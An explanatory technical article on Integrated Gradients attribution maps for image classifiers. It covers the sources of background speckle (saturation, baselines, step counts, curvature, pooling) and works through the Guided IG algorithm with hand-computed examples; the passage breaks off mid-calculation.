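# Guided Integrated Gradients and noise in pixel attributions

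## What Integrated Gradients computes and what noise looks like in its maps

Integrated Gradients (IG) explains a single prediction of a neural network. For an image classifier, it gives every pixel a number, called an *attribution*, which stands for that pixel's share in the network's score for one class. Displayed as an image, these numbers form an *attribution map*, also known as a saliency map. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as a standard tool. A well-known defect of IG is that it often credits pixels scattered over parts of the image unrelated to the predicted class. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) proposed a variant, Guided IG, that is meant to remove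 this stray credit. It keeps most of the original method but changes the order in which pixels move from their values in a blank image to their values in the real one.

### Class scores, gradients and saturation

An image classifier is a function that takes in pixel values and puts out class scores. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has a tutorial on IG that uses a network called Inception V1. An image for this network has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so 150,528 numbers go in. Out come 1,001 numbers, one for each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These raw scores, or *logits*, can take any value. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1, by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

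$$S_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The user picks one class, usually the one with the highest score, and decides whether to explain its logit or its probability. The chosen value is the output $F(x)$.

Two maps of the same photograph can differ solely because one explains the class logit and the other the class probability. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, point out that the slope of a class probability $S_t$ with respect to its own logit is $S_t(1-S_t)$. This factor is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99, so explaining the probability gives little weight to changes in the logit once the network is nearly certain. The probability also depends on the logits of the other classes, so a pixel can receive positive attribution for "house finch" by lowering the logit of another bird. The TensorFlow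 tutorial uses the probability, whereas Miglani and colleagues use the logit in their experiments.

The *gradient* of the output with respect to a pixel, written $\partial F/\partial x_i$, is the slope of $F$, or how much $F$ changes per unit of change in that pixel's value when all other pixels stay fixed. Computing gradients takes little compute because one backward pass through the network yields them for every pixel. The obvious way to explain a prediction is therefore to take the gradient at the image itself, perhaps multiplied by the pixel values, as early saliency methods did.

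Gradients can miss a feature's contribution because of *saturation*, the flattening of the output once the evidence for a class is strong enough. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If we compare the input $x=2$ with $x=0$, the output has risen from 0 to 1 entirely because of $x$. But the gradient at $x=2$ is zero, so using it as the attribution assigns $x$ no contribution.

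Real classifiers have the same kind of plateau. Miglani and colleagues faded a photograph of a harvester in from plain grey and recorded the "harvester" logit of the network Inception-v3. Nearly all of the rise came in the first third of the fade. On average, the logit had made 90% of its total rise by 28% of the way through the fade for Inception-v3, 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19. The gradient at the finished photograph is therefore measured where the logit has almost stopped rising.

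### The formula

IG avoids this by adding up gradients along the path from a blank image, called the *baseline* and written $x'$, to the real one. For photographs, the baseline is usually all black. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal and has a score close to zero, because the attributions then account for nearly all of the prediction. However, a pixel that already has the baseline's colour never changes along the path, so its attribution is exactly zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates this with a killer whale, whose black parts stay dark in the map when the baseline is black, however much they matter to the prediction.

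The journey itself is the *path*, a series of intermediate images $\gamma(\alpha)$ that starts at the baseline when $\alpha=0$ and arrives at the input when $\alpha=1$. For any such path, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$A_i = \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\, v_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

Here $g_i(\alpha)$ is the slope $\partial F/\partial x_i$ at the intermediate image $\gamma(\alpha)$, and $v_i(\alpha) = d\gamma_i/d\alpha$ is the rate at which the value of pixel $i$ changes. A pixel therefore receives attribution only while its value is changing, and the amount depends on the slope at that point on the path.

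IG uses the straight path, $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x-x')$. With a black baseline this amounts to turning up the brightness of the whole photograph. Each pixel moves at a constant speed, $x_i - x'_i$, which can come out of the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the saturating function above, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance travelled, 2, gives $x$ an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output.

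Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a real network, so software replaces it with a sum over $m$ equally spaced images:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they needed up to 1,000 for a translation network. The TensorFlow tutorial mentions step counts in the thousands. The exact attributions add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, so if the computed ones miss that total by much, $m$ needs to be larger.

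### A worked example

Take a "network" with two inputs that multiplies them, $F(x,y) = xy$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The slope with respect to $x$ is $y$, and the slope with respect to $y$ is $x$. On the straight path both inputs equal $\alpha$, so both slopes equal $\alpha$ as well, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_x = \mathrm{IG}_y = (1-0)\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = 0.5$$

The two halves add up to 1, the change in the output.

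The sum over steps gives slightly different numbers. With $m=10$, each input gets $(0.1 + 0.2 + \dots + 1.0)/10 = 0.55$, and the total is 1.10, an error of 10%. The total is 1.05 with $m=20$ and 1.01 with $m=100$. The TensorFlow code uses the trapezoidal rule, which averages each pair of neighbouring gradients before summing. This gives each input exactly 0.5 here because the gradient grows linearly.

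The even split depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work the same example from the baseline $(1,0)$ and get attributions of 0 for $x$ and 1 for $y$, because only $y$ changes between the baseline and the input. They regard both results as valid, since each makes a different comparison.

The attribution depends just as much on the path. Suppose we start again from the baseline $(0,0)$ but raise $x$ to 1 before changing $y$. While $x$ moves, $y$ is still zero, so the slope is zero and $x$ gets no credit. Then $y$ moves with a slope of 1 and gets all the credit. The total is 1 on either path, but the straight path gives 0.5 to each variable, while this one gives 0 to $x$ and 1 to $y$. Guided IG uses this freedom to choose a path, moving the pixels whose gradients are smallest in absolute value at each step. Despite the similar name, it is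 unrelated to Guided Backpropagation, a technique from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) that blocks negative gradients as they pass back through the network and uses neither a baseline nor a path.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a rule that is useful for testing an implementation. When the function is a product of powers and the baseline is zero, IG divides the output among the inputs in proportion to their exponents. For $x^2y$ at $(1,1)$, $x$ should receive two thirds of the output and $y$ one third.

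### The properties claimed for it

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG mainly from its mathematical properties, because they could find no experiment that separated the errors of an attribution method from those of the model. They claimed these:

- *Completeness*: the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- *Sensitivity*: a feature that alone changes the output gets a non-zero attribution, and a feature the function ignores gets zero.
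- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however differently their builders wired them.
- *Linearity*: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions.
- *Symmetry*: two features that could trade places without affecting the output get equal attributions, provided their values match in the input and in the baseline.

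All of these except symmetry hold for any path fixed in advance, and the 2017 paper used symmetry to single out the straight path. Symmetry alone is not enough to do this. As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recount, researchers later found other paths that preserve symmetry by running straight when the interchangeable features have matching values and bending otherwise. The straight path is the only one that qualifies if attributions must also stay the same under a change of units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, and no feature's value may reverse direction along the path.

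None of the five properties concerns where in a photograph the attribution falls, so a map can satisfy all five and still look like random noise.

### What the noise looks like

Kapishnikov and colleagues open their paper with a photograph of a house finch and the IG map for the prediction "house finch", computed from a black baseline. Some of the attribution falls on the bird, but a good deal is scattered over the background. Kim and colleagues describe this speckled look as characteristic of IG and blame it on the straight path, which Kapishnikov and colleagues consider a partial cause.

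The amount of speckle a reader sees depends partly on how the map is drawn. A colour image has three attributions per pixel, which software has to merge into one brightness. The greyscale view in the *Saliency Library*, from Google's PAIR research group, takes the absolute values of the three numbers and then combines them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adds the numbers first and then takes the absolute value. A pixel with +0.3 in red, −0.3 in green and 0 in blue therefore looks bright in the first kind of map and black in the second. Neither kind shows whether a pixel raises or lowers the class score, though PAIR's library also has a signed view that does. Both methods cap the brightest values at a chosen percentile so that a few extreme pixels don't make weaker ones hard to see. Because of these differences, maps are only comparable if they were drawn with the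 same code.

A harder problem is that attribution outside the object is not always an error. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* includes a goldfinch whose IG map highlights the green background, and a network could well have learned that goldfinches often appear with foliage. The article gives a clearer example with handwritten digits, altered so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the correct digit. A network trained on them scored above 99%. A simple edge detector produced a pleasing outline of the digit, while a close relative of IG highlighted the corner. Removing the corner patch showed that the network relied on it heavily, so anyone judging the two maps by eye would have picked the wrong one.

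Whether speckle is really noise is still an open question. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes it as uncertain whether the noise in gradient-based maps reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method. Attribution is properly called noise only when it falls on pixels that do not support the predicted class, and establishing that requires testing the model, not just looking at the map.

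### Why it matters to the person reading the map

Developers can use attribution maps to find out what a classifier relies on. In the TensorFlow tutorial, the map for a photograph of a fireboat highlights the water cannons and their jets more than the boat. A developer who saw this might wonder how the network would handle a fireboat that isn't spraying, and collect pictures of idle fireboats. That effort would be wasted if the bright pixels were noise. Detecting subtler faults requires even less noisy attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that a chemistry network gave identical attributions to atoms with different neighbours, and traced this to a flaw in the network's architecture.

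Noise is a greater concern in medical images, where the stakes are higher and the features of interest can be tiny. One example is the early signs of diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. On a retinal photograph, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the IG attributions were concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, with negative values in the interior and positive values around the rim. A speckle of noise can be about the same size. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a study in which ophthalmologists graded such photographs with the help of a model's predictions and IG heatmaps. Their accuracy rose overall but fell for patients who did not have the disease. The study does not attribute that drop to the heatmaps, though bright spots on a healthy retina could plausibly mislead a grader.

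Some systems turn the pixels into marks on the image. The screening software in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* runs IG with 20 steps whenever its prediction is positive, groups the resulting pixels into clusters with a minimum size of four, and circles each cluster for the human grader. With such a low minimum, a few noisy pixels close together could produce a circle where there is no lesion.

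## Finding out why irrelevant pixels receive attribution

Background speckle in an IG map can come from the arithmetic, the baseline, the path or the network itself, and the remedy depends on the cause. Guided IG is meant to address the path. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that IG's straight path runs through regions where the gradient is large but mostly unrelated to the change in the output, and they present this as one source of noise among several.

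### Gradients that point sideways

The gradient at any point on the path is an arrow in the space of all pixel values. One component of the arrow lies along the path and determines how fast the output changes as the image brightens. The rest is perpendicular to the path and has no effect on the output along it, but it does affect the attributions of individual pixels, because IG multiplies slope by distance separately for each pixel.

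Suppose two pixels both rise by 1 over some stretch of the path, where the output's gradient with respect to them is (5, −4). The output rises by 1, and IG attributes +5 to the first pixel and −4 to the second. The gradient's component along the path, (0.5, 0.5), accounts for the whole rise. The component perpendicular to the path, (4.5, −4.5), adds nothing to the total but makes both pixels bright in a map of absolute values. The full gradient is about nine times as long as its component along the path (6.4 versus 0.71).

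Kapishnikov and colleagues report a similar ratio for real classifiers, with the gradient about ten times larger than its component along the path. For their example photograph, the output hardly changes after the first 30% of the path, but the gradient stays large to the end. Their explanation is that every image on the path has some close neighbours with very high scores and others with very low scores, so the surface beside the path is steep.

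The ratio alone proves little, because a mostly sideways gradient is expected in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Even a gradient pointing in a random direction would have only about 1/388 of its length along the path. The sideways components affect the final attributions only to the extent that they don't cancel over the path. If the two slopes above were −4 and 5 on the next stretch, the pixels would end up with 1 each, but if they were 5 and −4 again, the pixels would end up with 10 and −8. Over 200 steps, independent random components would average out to about 7% of their typical size.

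For the house finch photograph, Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the gradients at three points on the path with those at all other steps. They found that the gradients were correlated, so their sideways components add up. The diagnosis depends heavily on this result, which is plotted for only one photograph.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) assumes the opposite, that gradient noise is independent from one point on the path to the next. Under this assumption, it derives that weighting each gradient by $\alpha$ cuts the variance of the attributions to a third. An experiment confirms this for functions of three variables, but the researchers added the independent noise themselves, so the result isn't evidence about real networks. The weighting also halves the attributions of a linear model, so the standard deviation of the noise becomes about 15%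 larger relative to the signal.

### A pixel that matters only halfway

A pixel can also get undeserved credit when the sideways components cancel perfectly. Take

$$F(x,y) = x + 3x(1-x)y$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Think of $x$ as a pixel on the bird and $y$ as one in the background. When $x=0$ the output is 0 whatever $y$ is, and when $x=1$ the output is 1 whatever $y$ is. The background pixel matters only while the bird is partly lit.

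The slopes are $\partial F/\partial x = 1 + 3(1-2x)y$ and $\partial F/\partial y = 3x(1-x)$. On the straight path both inputs equal $\alpha$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_x = \int_0^1 (1 + 3\alpha - 6\alpha^2)\,d\alpha = 0.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_y = \int_0^1 (3\alpha - 3\alpha^2)\,d\alpha = 0.5$$

IG gives half the credit to a pixel that has no effect on the output at either end of the path. The difference between the two slopes, $1-3\alpha^2$, integrates to zero, so the gradient's component perpendicular to the path sums to zero. The pixel's credit comes from the middle of the path, where $x$ is near 0.5 and the slope with respect to $y$ reaches 0.75.

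This limits what removing sideways components can achieve. *IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) splits each step of the path into a part along the gradient, which accounts for the whole change in output, and a "noise direction" along which the output stays constant, then discards the noise direction. In this example, it still attributes about 0.32 to $y$. Guided IG attributes zero to $y$ because it moves $y$ first, while $x$ is still 0.

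The value 0.5 is a correct average over the intermediate images, since the model's output does respond to $y$ in some of them. But it misleads a user who wants to know whether $y$ matters in the real image.

### Too few steps

The error of the sum that approximates the integral varies from pixel to pixel, so a coarse sum can produce speckle by itself. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error. For $m$ equal steps it is

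$$|\text{error}| \lesssim \frac{1}{2m}\,\overline{|g'|}$$

where $\overline{|g'|}$ is the average rate at which the quantity under the integral changes along the path. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly halves the bound.

Doubling the step count and comparing the two maps pixel by pixel tests whether the original count was high enough. Comparing the sum of the attributions with $F(x)-F(x')$ is useful but not enough, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the total. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) made a pixel-by-pixel comparison with 300-step maps and found that 128 steps were enough for AlexNet, an early image classifier. Other models can need many more. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) found that IG settled at around 500 steps for three families of language models, but used 1,000 for a fourth, Qwen, which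 needed more.

Adding steps doesn't remove attribution that is present in the exact integral. In the example above, ten steps give $x$ 0.34 and $y$ 0.495, a total of 0.835 instead of 1. A hundred steps bring the total to 0.985, but $y$ still gets 0.5. Real maps seem to behave the same way. Kapishnikov and colleagues still found noisy IG maps at 200 steps, and in *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), concentrating the steps where the output changes fastest made only a minor difference to ordinary IG. Using too few steps is worth ruling out first because it can distort every other check, but it is unlikely to explain the speckle in a well-converged map.

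### The baseline

The baseline determines which intermediate images the path passes through. It also sets the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a black baseline gives bright pixels more weight and dark pixels little or none. Recomputing the map from a white baseline, then from one or more images of random noise, shows which speckle depends on the baseline, because that speckle moves or disappears.

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested how much the choice of baseline matters using a localisation score, which measures how well high attributions coincide with the object marked by human annotators. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For IG on an Inception network, the score was 0.655 with a black baseline, 0.667 averaged over black and white, and 0.689 averaged over two random images. On retinal photographs, the score fell from 0.833 with black to 0.791 with the two random images. The baseline affects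 the score, but none of these choices came close to 1. Part of the gain on natural images may come from averaging two maps, which reduces noise of any origin.

Every alternative baseline has its own artefacts. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains that a blurred copy of the photograph gives more attribution to edges and fine texture, because smooth areas barely differ from their blurred versions. A single random image leaves gaps in the attribution wherever its pixels happen to match the photograph. Averaging over many random images fills these gaps but needs more gradient evaluations to converge.

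### Saturation

As the first section described, the "harvester" logit stops rising early in the fade from grey to the full photograph. Miglani and colleagues found that the flat stretch that follows often contributes most of the map. They cut the path at the point where the logit had made 90% of its rise and computed a separate map for each part. By completeness, the attributions from the flat part sum to 10% of the change in output. But their absolute values added up to about 2.5 times those from the rising part on Inception-v3, and 1.8 times on ResNet-50 and VGG-19, averaged over 2,500 ImageNet photographs.

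The flat part therefore dominates the full map. On Inception-v3, the full map had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the map from the flat part and 0.63 with the one from the rising part (1 means identical up to scale). The two partial maps had a similarity of only 0.26. The map from the flat part looked noisier and was less accurate at ranking pixels by their effect on the network's output. Miglani and colleagues tested this by replacing pixels with the baseline grey, once starting from the highest attribution and once from the lowest, and measuring the gap between the two output curves (larger is better). The gap was 0.28 for the rising part, 0.16 for the flat part and 0.25 for the full map.

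These results fit the diagnosis of Kapishnikov and colleagues. If the output is flat along the path while the gradient is large, the gradient must be almost perpendicular to the path. Saturation is therefore more a description of where on the path these perpendicular gradients build up than a competing cause. Some papers use the word differently. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe saturation as a gradient near zero where the function is locally flat. This holds for a function of one variable, but an image network's output can stay flat as the image brightens and still change steeply in thousands of other directions.

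The network's internal features also settle before the image reaches full brightness. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) tracked the activations of an Inception network as 30 photographs brightened. Beyond 60% brightness, the activations in the deepest Inception layer were almost identical to those for the full image, with a cosine distance below 0.01.

Checking for this cause takes little extra computation because IG already computes the gradients. Plotting the logit and the length of the gradient against $\alpha$ shows whether there is a stretch where the logit is flat but the gradient is not. Summing the steps before and after the 90% point separately then gives two maps. If the background speckle appears mainly in the later map, it comes from the saturated stretch. The weighting by $\alpha$ that Kamalov and colleagues propose would make such speckle more prominent, since it gives the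 most weight to the end of the path.

### Curvature of the network's surface

Gradients can also change sharply between images that look the same. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered photographs in ways that were hard to see and barely changed the network's output. These alterations could make the attribution map of a dog photograph resemble that of a cat photograph. This worked for all six explanation methods they tried, including IG, on 100 images per method.

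They trace the problem to curvature. Consider all the images that produce the same output as a given photograph. They form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a small move along it turns the gradient a long way. For two such images $p$ and $p_0$, with $h$ the gradient scaled to length 1, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p,p_0)$$

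Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature, $d$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The parameter $\beta$ belongs to *softplus*, a smooth replacement for ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$$

A large $\beta$ reproduces the kink of ReLU closely, and a small one rounds it off.

The theorem covers the plain gradient, not IG, and the experiments used images designed to deceive. Miglani and colleagues tested a more ordinary disturbance by adding faint random noise to photographs ten times and recording the largest change in the IG map. This change averaged 57% of the map's size for Inception-v3 and 81% for ResNet-50. Maps from the rising part of the path changed less, so the effects of saturation and curvature are hard to separate here too.

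A user can repeat this test by adding faint noise to the photograph, confirming that the class score has barely changed, and recomputing the map. If the speckle moves, it depends on local details of the surface. A second check is to replace every ReLU with softplus, but only when computing the map. Dombrowski and colleagues found that setting softplus's $\beta$ parameter to around 1 works well. The smoothed network is a different function, so the user needs to compare its class scores with the original network's before trusting the cleaner map.

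### Pooling and fine detail

Some speckle comes from the network's architecture. Many image networks shrink their internal maps by *max-pooling*, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. During backpropagation, the gradient goes entirely to that value's position, and the other positions get zero. *Average-pooling* would spread the gradient evenly over the block. *Striding*, which applies a filter at intervals, such as every second position, can also leave a regular pattern in the gradient.

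In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the amount of fine detail in a ResNet50's gradients layer by layer and found a jump at each max-pooling operation. The jumps also appeared in an untrained copy, so they can occur without any learning. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly changed how much fine detail the gradients contained. A gradient without its finest detail predicted the network's response to small changes almost as well as the full gradient, which suggests that much of this detail carries no information.

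One way to check for this cause is to apply a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps coarse structure. On the straight path, the filter only needs to be applied once, to the average of the gradients over all steps, before multiplying by $x-x'$. After filtering, the attributions generally no longer sum to the change in output. The cut-off needs tuning for each network and method. In one illustration by Muzellec and colleagues, a cut-off of 10 cycles per image worked best, and 5 left the map too diffuse.

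A filtered map should predict the network's behaviour better as well as look smoother, since blurring makes any image look smoother. For IG on ResNet50, filtering raised a faithfulness score from 0.24 to 0.31. The score is based on how the output changes as pixels are added or removed in order of attribution. Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off that maximised this score on other images. Filtering made the map slightly less stable under added noise, and its overall benefit was smaller for a vision transformer. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) warns that smoothing can make a map clearer while moving it away from the original model.

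Gradients are rich in fine detail partly because of pooling and partly because taking a slope amplifies fast variation in any function. For example, a ripple $\sin(\omega z)$ has slope $\omega\cos(\omega z)$, so a ripple ten times finer has a slope ten times steeper. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves a general version of this, and also proves that averaging over disturbed inputs dampens fast variation.

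The straight path introduces texture at the same rate as outlines. Kim and colleagues argue that the network responds erratically to texture before there is a recognisable object. For a photograph of a water tower, they show that IG accumulates noisy gradients along the whole path. On a path that introduces coarse structure first, attribution builds up only once the tower has taken shape.

### Unnatural intermediate images

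The straight path passes through dimmed photographs that are not much like the pictures a classifier trained on, which *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) identifies as a weakness. The paper uses a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic. A user with a suitable generative model could test the idea by computing IG along such a path.

The evidence so far suggests that realism alone doesn't help much. Kim and colleagues compared several paths on ImageNet using a faithfulness score, which is higher when adding a map's top pixels quickly restores the prediction and removing them quickly destroys it. On ResNet18, IG scored 0.159 and two methods that use realistic paths scored 0.150 and 0.160, while Guided IG scored 0.251. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) gives a likely reason, which is that a path close to real data may still pass through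 regions with large gradients. The comparison is not decisive, because a generative model only approximates the set of natural images.

### Speckle that reflects the network

These checks show what the speckle depends on in the computation, but they can't show that the network ignores the speckled pixels. Sometimes a map full of speckle is correct. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* includes a set of handwritten digits with random noise scattered over every image, where the strength of the noise encodes the digit. A network trained on these images scored above 99%. Its attribution map looked just like an untrained network's, because the trained network had learned to use the scattered noise.

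Photographs can contain similar cues, such as the green background behind the goldfinch. Speckle is more likely to reflect pixels the model uses if it remains with more integration steps, a different baseline and faint added noise, and also appears in the map from the part of the path where the class score rises. Settling the question requires changing those pixels in the photograph and measuring whether the class score changes.

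## Computing a Guided IG map step by step

The straight path depends on the baseline and the photograph but not on the classifier, so IG runs every network on the same series of dimmed images. Kapishnikov and colleagues wanted a path that avoids steep, unrelated gradients, which lie in different places for different networks, so they let the path depend on the network too. They call any method that does this an *adaptive path method*, and Guided IG is their example.

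### The noise objective

An adaptive path, written $\gamma^F$, still starts at the baseline and ends at the photograph, and pixels earn credit along it by the general path formula from the first section. That leaves open which path to take. Ideally, Kapishnikov and colleagues would take the path that minimises

$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial F(\gamma^F(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma^F_i}\,\frac{d\gamma^F_i}{d\alpha}\right| d\alpha$$

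Without the absolute value bars, the objective would be the sum of all attributions, which equals $F(x)-F(x')$ on every path. The bars stop positive and negative credits from canceling. When the two pixels from earlier rise together with slopes of 5 and −4, the output rises by 1 but the objective grows by 9. The objective is always at least the absolute change in the output, and equals it only if no pixel ever pushes the output in the opposite direction.

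Minimising it exactly would require knowing the network's output at every point in the space of images. Even if each of the 150,528 colour values could only be at its baseline or its final value, there would be $2^{150,528}$ possible intermediate images, and paths also pass through the values in between. Nor do paths have to stay between the baseline and the photograph, since a pixel could overshoot its final value and come back. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that the best path could go arbitrarily far away.

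At each step, Guided IG moves the pixels with the smallest absolute slopes, a greedy rule that uses only the gradient at the current image. A pixel must cover a fixed distance from its baseline value to its final one, so moving it while its slope is small keeps its credit small. Pixels with steep slopes move later, when their slopes may have shrunk or grown, and the rule cannot predict which. In their paper on Spectral IG, Kim and colleagues point out that greedy selection has no optimality guarantee like the one for their own path, although they add that such a guarantee doesn't make attributions faithful to the model.

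### The algorithm

The procedure needs a number of steps $T$ and a fraction $p$, which Kapishnikov and colleagues set to 10%. It measures progress by the *L1 distance* to the photograph, which is the sum over all pixels of the absolute difference between current and final values. Let $D$ be this distance at the baseline. The current image starts as the baseline, all attributions start at zero, and each step $t$ from 1 to $T$ goes as follows:

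1. Compute the gradient of the output at the current image.
2. Exclude every pixel that has already reached its final value. The pseudocode does this by setting the pixel's gradient to infinity, so that it never ranks among the smallest.
3. Select the fraction $p$ of pixels with the smallest absolute gradients. Call this set $S$.
4. Work out how far to move them. The L1 distance should be down to $D(1-t/T)$ by the end of the step. If it is currently $d$, and the pixels in $S$ account for $d_S$ of it, then
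$$\delta = \frac{d - D(1-t/T)}{d_S}$$
is the share of its remaining distance that each selected pixel has to cover.
5. If $\delta$ is at most 1, move each selected pixel by that share. If it is more than 1, move the selected pixels all the way to their final values.
6. Add gradient times change in value to the attribution of every pixel that moved.
7. If $\delta$ was more than 1, go back to number 2 and select more pixels, using the same gradient. Otherwise, start the next step.

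A "pixel" here, as in the paper, is a single colour value. The red value at one point in the photograph can change long before the green and blue values there, so the intermediate images can contain colours that are in neither the baseline nor the photograph.

For an image with 150,528 values, a fraction of 10% selects about 15,053 at each step. With 200 steps, each must remove 0.5% of the total distance. If the selected values account for a tenth of that distance, they each move 5% of the way in the first step. The network then computes a new gradient, and a value that moved in one step may or may not be selected in the next. The number of steps is therefore independent of the fraction, and a fraction of 10% doesn't mean that the image is complete after ten steps.

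The case $\delta > 1$ arises when the selected pixels have little distance left to move, for example because they are nearly black in the photograph and the baseline is black. The algorithm then sets them to their values in the photograph and selects more pixels without computing a new gradient. This saves a pass through the network, but the attributions for the later pixels use a gradient computed on a slightly earlier image.

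### No mask and no regions

Guided IG assigns attributions to pixels and does not separate the object from the background, though pictures of it can give that impression. Kapishnikov and colleagues show a flower pot at three stages of the IG and Guided IG paths. Halfway along the IG path, the whole photograph is at half brightness. Halfway along the Guided IG path, some parts are almost complete and others are still dark, and the final map has less speckle outside the pot than IG's map. The name of the function that computes a map in PAIR's library, `GetMask`, adds to the confusion, because the function returns attributions.

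The algorithm works on a list of gradients and a list of distances. It uses no masks or regions, and it ignores each pixel's position and the values of its neighbours. Shuffling the pixels, and rearranging the network's first layer to match, would shuffle the attributions but leave their values unchanged. Any concentration of attribution on the object results from the order in which pixels move.

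That order doesn't always give the object more credit than the background. A patch of plain feathers with small slopes moves early and gets little credit, even though it belongs to the bird. A background pixel whose slope stays steep has to move eventually, and it then gets full credit for its slope at that point. Guided IG doesn't exclude any pixels, so a dark area in its map means that the pixels there had small slopes when they moved, that they hardly differed from the baseline, or that their positive and negative credits cancelled.

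### The example worked by hand

The previous section used the function

$$F(x,y) = x + 3x(1-x)y$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, where $x$ is the bird pixel and $y$ the background pixel. The slopes are $\partial F/\partial x = 1+3(1-2x)y$ and $\partial F/\partial y = 3x(1-x)$.

At the baseline the slopes are 1 and 0, so Guided IG moves $y$. As long as $x$ is 0, the slope for $y$ stays at 0 while the slope for $x$ grows from 1 to 4. So $y$ goes all the way to 1 and earns nothing. Only $x$ is left, and with $y=1$ its slope is $4-6x$. It earns

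$$\int_0^1 (4-6x)\,dx = 4-3 = 1$$

Guided IG therefore gives $(1, 0)$ where IG gave $(0.5, 0.5)$.

With a finite number of steps, the algorithm only approximates this result. Here is every step for $T=4$, with a fraction that selects one pixel at a time. The total distance is 2, so each step covers 0.5.

| Step | Image at the start $(x,y)$ | Slope for $x$ | Slope for $y$ | Move | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
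| 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | $y$ to 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0 | $y$ to 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 4 | excluded | $x$ to 0.5 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | 1 | excluded | $x$ to 1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

The background pixel correctly gets 0, but the bird pixel gets 2.5 instead of 1. For any even number of steps $T$, $x$ gets $1+6/T$, which is 1.03 for 200 steps. The IG sum from the first section is more accurate at 200 steps, with a total of 0.9925. Guided IG has a larger error because $x$ travels its whole distance in half of the steps, over a stretch where its slope changes faster. To test an implementation, these results can be compared with its output for 200 steps, with one pixel selected at a time and no limit on how far the path strays. It should return 1.03 for the bird pixel and 0 for the background pixel.

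A trace with $T=3$ shows the effect of reusing a gradient. The second step has to cover two thirds, but $y$ has only a third of its distance left. So $y$ finishes, and $x$ covers the rest of the step using the slope of 3 it had before $y$ moved, although its slope is now 4.

### The greedy path can score worse than the straight one

Guided IG's answer in this example looks right, but its path does badly on the objective that the method is meant to approximate. While $x$ moves, its slope $4-6x$ is positive up to $x=2/3$ and negative after that. The output climbs from 0 to 4/3 and then falls back to 1, so the noise objective is

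$$\tfrac{4}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{5}{3} \approx 1.67$$

On the straight path, it is

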